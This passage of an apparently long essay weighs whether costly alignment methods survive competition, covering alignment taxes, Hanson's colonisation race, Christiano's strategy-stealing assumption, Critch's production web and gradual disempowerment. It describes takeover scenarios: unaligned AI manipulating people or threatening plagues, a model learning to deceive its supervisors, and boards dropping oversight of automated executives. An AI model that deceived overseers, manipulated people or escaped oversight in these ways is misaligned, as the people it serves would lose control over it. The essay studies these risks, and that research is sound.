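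This is some evidence that the fastest kind of takeoff had not begun by September 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary a lot. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. The effect has also been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

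Passing 15% might speed up progress only briefly. Automated researchers still need computing power for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A shortage of data, or of people with good research taste, could also stop the acceleration. Alternatively, AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work customers pay for. In that case, a developer could be months into a takeoff while its market share had hardly changed.

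If a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't happen, the takeoff will probably be long, and a single delay of a few months will matter less. A small growth disadvantage would still need a long time to decide the outcome. Going from a 10% share to half in three years takes a growth advantage of 0.73 a year, which more than doubles the odds annually. Doing it in ten years takes 0.22. Both figures are much larger than the 0.043 in the server example, so in most of the forecast takeoffs, differences in growth alone would not drive out a method that slows growth as little as gatekeeping does. Delay and fear of losing are more likely to drive it out.

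### Whether selection ever ends

A competitive disadvantage too small to matter during a takeoff could still matter over the following centuries, unless something stops selection. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one way selection might stop. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to establish a *singleton*, a single decision-making body at the highest level with no rivals. Nobody could then overtake it by skipping safety, so it could take slow or resource-intensive precautions indefinitely.

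A singleton run by a badly aligned system would also be safe from competitors, so nobody could replace it with something better. Even without outside rivals, a singleton's own departments, or copies of its AI, might still compete for resources, and it would have to keep those that seized the most from taking over.

Hanson argued that competition might return anyway once civilisation spreads to the stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) considers colonists who land at a star, build up its resources, and launch "seeds" towards new stars. Whoever arrives first keeps the star. If each colony launches N seeds and an average of one in A succeeds, the line of colonies grows by a factor of N / A in each generation.

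If N / A stayed above 1 at the front, some colonists could give up a little of that growth to move faster, and they would pull ahead. After enough repetitions, only colonists who have traded all their spare growth for speed remain at the front, so N / A = 1 there. A colony at the front might launch a thousand seeds and expect one to survive. Colonists who kept resources for art or comfort would have fallen behind long before.

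A central government could prevent this race only if it acted early. While the home system is still growing and its technology is improving quickly, the government can send better ships to overrun colonists who break its rules. Once technology stops improving, the government can't catch anyone who left near the highest possible speed. In Hanson's example of successful control, a government would have to keep nearly all colonists and their descendants to the same aims for a million years.

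Hanson claimed only a 5% or greater chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He found that selection is weak behind the colonisation front. Colonists can leave a few settlers at each star without losing much speed, and those settlers could defend themselves against latecomers using few resources. So most of the colonised region might reflect whatever the settlers happened to value.

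The strength of selection at the front depends on the number of generations. If one type of colonist gains 1% on another in each generation, its odds take about 220 generations to grow ninefold. In ten generations they rise by only 10%. Hanson assumes many short hops, because seeds fail more often the farther they travel. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts his model with one of long-range colonisation, which has few generations and in which competition might lead to different strategies. The disagreement depends partly on whether engineers could build a probe that survives a very long journey.

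Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, has argued that even a long race need not favour colonists who value nothing but expansion. In his example, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand almost as fast as possible until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can, and only then spend its resources on what it values. Until then, its probes only have to carry the instructions for doing so, which Shulman suggests might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of ten billion light years, a probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the differences due to luck.

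Even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but the race ends before it matters because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. Probes could also correct errors by comparing spare copies of their instructions, which would make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things.

Shulman's argument works only if a civilisation is patient enough to put off nearly everything it values for billions of years. It also concerns the disadvantage of *keeping* values that an AI system already has. Gatekeeping's four months are spent finding out whether the system has the right values, and a developer can't put that off until the race is over.

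## Whether an uncompetitive method can still be a solution

Suppose the premises of the competition argument are true, and systems that don't use some costly alignment method come to predominate. The argument's last step is that the method doesn't solve the alignment problem. Whether this follows depends on what a solution has to do.

### Four meanings of "solution"

People can mean at least four things when they call an alignment method a solution:

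- **Effective:** systems that use it reliably do what their developers or users intend.
- **Self-spreading:** every developer will use it even if nobody forces them to.
- **Risk-reducing:** the world is safer with it than without it, even if some developers skip it.
- **A bridge:** it works for long enough that something better can replace it.

The competition argument directly concerns only whether a method is self-spreading. If Birch skips gatekeeping and outgrows Alder, not everyone uses gatekeeping, but Alder's own systems are as safe as before. Whether the method reduces total risk or serves as a bridge depends on facts outside the argument, such as how dangerous Birch's systems are and how soon a replacement arrives.

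A weak method can fail even in a laboratory with no rivals. In debate and similar methods, developers rely on trusted models to supervise the training of a new one. Christiano has argued that if the supervisors can't keep up with the new model, it may learn to deceive them. But because one developer controls all of these models, it could hold the new one back until its supervisors can follow it, which would make the product worse without making it unsafe. Christiano doubted that this would work reliably.

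Carlsmith sets a different standard, under which people have *solved* the problem only if they also gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI. People who never build such AI have *avoided* the problem, and people who build it and prevent disaster, but miss most of the benefits, have *handled* it. He adds that handling the problem may not be enough in the long term if people need those benefits to stay safe. A method could therefore prevent disaster and still not count as a solution by Carlsmith's standard, because it gives up most of the benefits.

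### A method that costs 10%

Suppose a method adds 10% to a developer's costs but causes no delay or loss of performance. Ten developers of equal size each spend $20 billion a year. For each developer, the method reduces the annual chance that its systems cause a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%.

The method removes four-fifths of the danger, so it is effective by most standards. It would be just as effective whether it cost 1% or 50%.

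The method would not spread on its own. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $100 billion, the method saves that company an expected $0.8 billion a year, which is less than the $2 billion a year each developer would pay for it. If the catastrophe would also cost everyone else $10 trillion, one developer's use of the method saves the rest of the world an expected $80 billion a year, but the developer receives none of that benefit.

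Now suppose six developers use the method anyway, because their managers care about outsiders. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

| Developers using the method | In one year | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| Six | 5.1% | 14% | 41% |
| All ten | 2.0% | 6% | 18% |

If six developers use the method, the yearly risk falls by almost half. The other four could cancel that benefit by racing harder, but each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to rise from 1% to 2.2%.

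Whether the method is a good temporary solution depends on how long people need it. Suppose the developers who skip it have a growth advantage of 0.1 a year. They start with 40% of the market and have 47% after three years and 64% after ten. If a replacement without this disadvantage arrives after three years, developers who use the method still produce most AI. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be 41% even if market shares never changed. A long wait is dangerous mainly because the yearly risks add up, and the shift in market share makes this worse.

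### The case for requiring competitiveness

A method doesn't protect anyone if no developer adopts it, and partial adoption can still leave most of the risk in place. In the example, when six developers use the method, the other four account for more than three-quarters of the remaining risk.

Partial adoption helps much less if each careless developer is very dangerous. Suppose ten developers each build a system, and every system without the method has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, while systems with it are perfectly safe. A catastrophe is 99.9% likely if no developer uses the method, and still 94% likely if six do. The method hardly reduces total risk unless nearly everyone uses it, so if nothing can force developers to adopt it, it has to spread on its own to do much good. People who expect a single misaligned superintelligence to be fatal therefore have a strong reason to insist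 that alignment methods be competitive.

Researchers' time is also scarce. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that alignment taxes hinder adoption, and that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant ones. If researchers spend a year on a method that doubles the cost of AI, it may never be used, when work on a cheaper method might have protected millions of people. Christiano warned that people can also easily persuade themselves that a high cost will turn out to be acceptable.

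### The case for costly methods

A known but costly method gives governments something specific to require. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax credits Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it, through persuasion or coordination. The second approach is possible only if somebody has developed a method worth adopting. Christiano told Filan that without one, people can only ask developers to stop.

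In the example, a law requiring all ten developers to use the method would cost them $20 billion a year in total. It would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 7.6 percentage points, which is worth about $760 billion a year. No developer would fall behind the others, because a cost they all share cancels out of the odds formula. The competition argument depends on there being no such law, now or in the future, but lawmakers are more likely to pass one if they can point to a method that works.

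Research on an uncompetitive method isn't wasted if the method later becomes competitive. Anthropic's researchers developed misuse classifiers that need very little compute by improving a first version that needed much more, and they might never have found the efficient design if they had refused to work on the earlier one. Proof that no competitive method exists would also be useful. Christiano has written that if his goals for alignment research turn out to be impossible, knowing exactly how impossible would help people build institutions to cope.

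A developer may also need the method for only a few systems over a few years, for example while those systems help find a replacement. Market competition often takes longer than that to eliminate a moderately costly method. Some people think the first sufficiently powerful safe system could even prevent unsafe ones, for example by helping its owner buy or control rival projects.

This case is strong for a method that makes AI 10% more expensive, since governments already impose larger costs on some industries. It is much weaker for one that makes AI ten times as expensive, because a law requiring it would be hard to pass and very profitable to evade. Competitiveness is therefore a good reason to choose one effective method over another, but if only one effective method is available, being uncompetitive is a poor reason to dismiss it.

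### Whether a competitive method is enough

Even if researchers find a method that gives developers no competitive disadvantage and so no reason to skip it, people might still lose control of the future to AI systems that somebody builds without it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out what would have to be true for people to keep control. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans would have to be able to use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

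The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can sometimes "steal" an opponent's strategy by copying it. If an unaligned AI could gain power by investing in better chips, an aligned AI could make the same investment and let its owners decide how to use the profits.

Christiano credits Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, with an argument for why this matters. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99% in 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can do whatever the unaligned AI can do, by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as it does, so humans keep 99% of the total influence.

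Christiano lists a number of ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that alignment may simply be too hard. If every powerful AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one would be a good strategy for somebody who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. But several other failures could happen even with a free and effective alignment method:

- Humans are fragile. An AI that needs no food or clean air can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make an equivalent threat.
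- An AI can manipulate people into wanting the wrong things, and their own aligned AI systems may then pursue those things.
- AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier than humans to agree on a compromise and act together.
- People want other things besides influence over the distant future.

The share of its resources that each side devotes to gaining influence can make a large difference. If humans hold 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of them to gaining influence, while the unaligned AI devotes its entire 1%, the two sides are investing 9.9% and 1% of the total. The AI's share of influence could then be about 9% instead of 1%.

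Christiano added in the comments on the post that people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even if other people know how to build an aligned one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a more basic objection there. An AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. An unaligned AI might have a subtle strategy available that an aligned AI's user might not understand well enough to approve. Dai thought that keeping an AI under control was therefore in tension with keeping it competitive. Christiano replied that the AI should act on what its user would want on reflection, with help from still smarter AI in judging which resources are worth having. This would let the AI use strategies that its user can't follow. But the user would then have to trust the AI's judgement about what the user would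 want, which makes the alignment method harder to get right.

Dai also suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal rather than an assumption. Christiano agreed that the goal could use a better name. The goal is broader than making alignment methods competitive, since it also includes protecting people from manipulation and physical threats.

### Companies that stop checking

Competition might displace humans even if nobody builds an AI that disobeys its owner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction and robots, until they no longer need human workers or customers. They sell goods so cheaply that it is hard to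 show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving human interests, nobody can stop them, and drinking water, farmland and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and someone else can take the lead. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system may not be enough, and that reducing the competitive pressure on all AI systems might even be easier.

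Christiano objected that the AI systems in these stories seem misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and still use its profits as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why their owners lose control of the output. If oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as they had worked to build factories.

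Critch answered with the example of a company run by an automated chief executive. At first, the board meets regularly with the executive to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. The automated executive has followed its instructions throughout.

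Small departures from what people want could add up. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. So if each decision preserved 99.99% of what people value, almost nothing would be left after a million decisions. This is a reason not to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned", but it isn't a forecast, because it assumes that the losses compound and that nobody ever corrects them.

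In Critch's example, the board's meetings are an alignment method, and the board gives them up because they make the company less competitive. If the executive could stay equally faithful to the board's wishes without them, the board would lose nothing by cancelling them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether humans can ever keep control without a competitive disadvantage. Christiano thinks the disadvantage of preserving human values is very small even over cosmic timescales, for reasons like Shulman's. Critch accepts that it is tiny in the long run, but he thinks ignoring human values gives a larger advantage early in a takeoff, when it could decide who wins.

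Critch would rather have one more researcher work on how companies and countries can reach agreements than on making alignment cheaper, though he grants that cheaper alignment would make the boards' choice less tempting. One commenter replied that people with aligned AI could ask it to design the agreements. That might work if they ask while they still have enough control to carry them out.

### Societies that no longer need people

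In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. Voting and consumer choice also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

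In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and people have less money to influence what companies produce. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers also has less reason to please its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their populations.

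When people lose influence in one part of society, this can weaken their influence in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against restrictions. If the government instead taxes those profits and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the state just when it needs them less. All this can happen while each AI system does what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

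A cheap and effective alignment method might even speed up this process. A hospital has reason to keep human staff while AI makes unpredictable mistakes, but it loses that reason once AI reliably does what the hospital intends.

Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that would limit AI's influence, such as mandatory human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue. These rules sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, so companies have an incentive to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. This is the competition argument applied to human involvement instead of an alignment method. Kulveit and colleagues expect the rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, but think they may still be important steps towards something more robust.

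Their argument describes how people could lose influence but doesn't show how likely this is. It depends on AI becoming a better substitute for humans in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

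People who own shares in AI companies might also keep their influence after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, citing England's landed aristocrats, who started out wealthy but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Unlike the aristocrats, people with aligned AI might have advisers as capable as their competitors. One remedy that Kulveit and colleagues propose is AI delegates that can represent people's interests and keep up with the competition, which would require the delegates to be both aligned and competitive.
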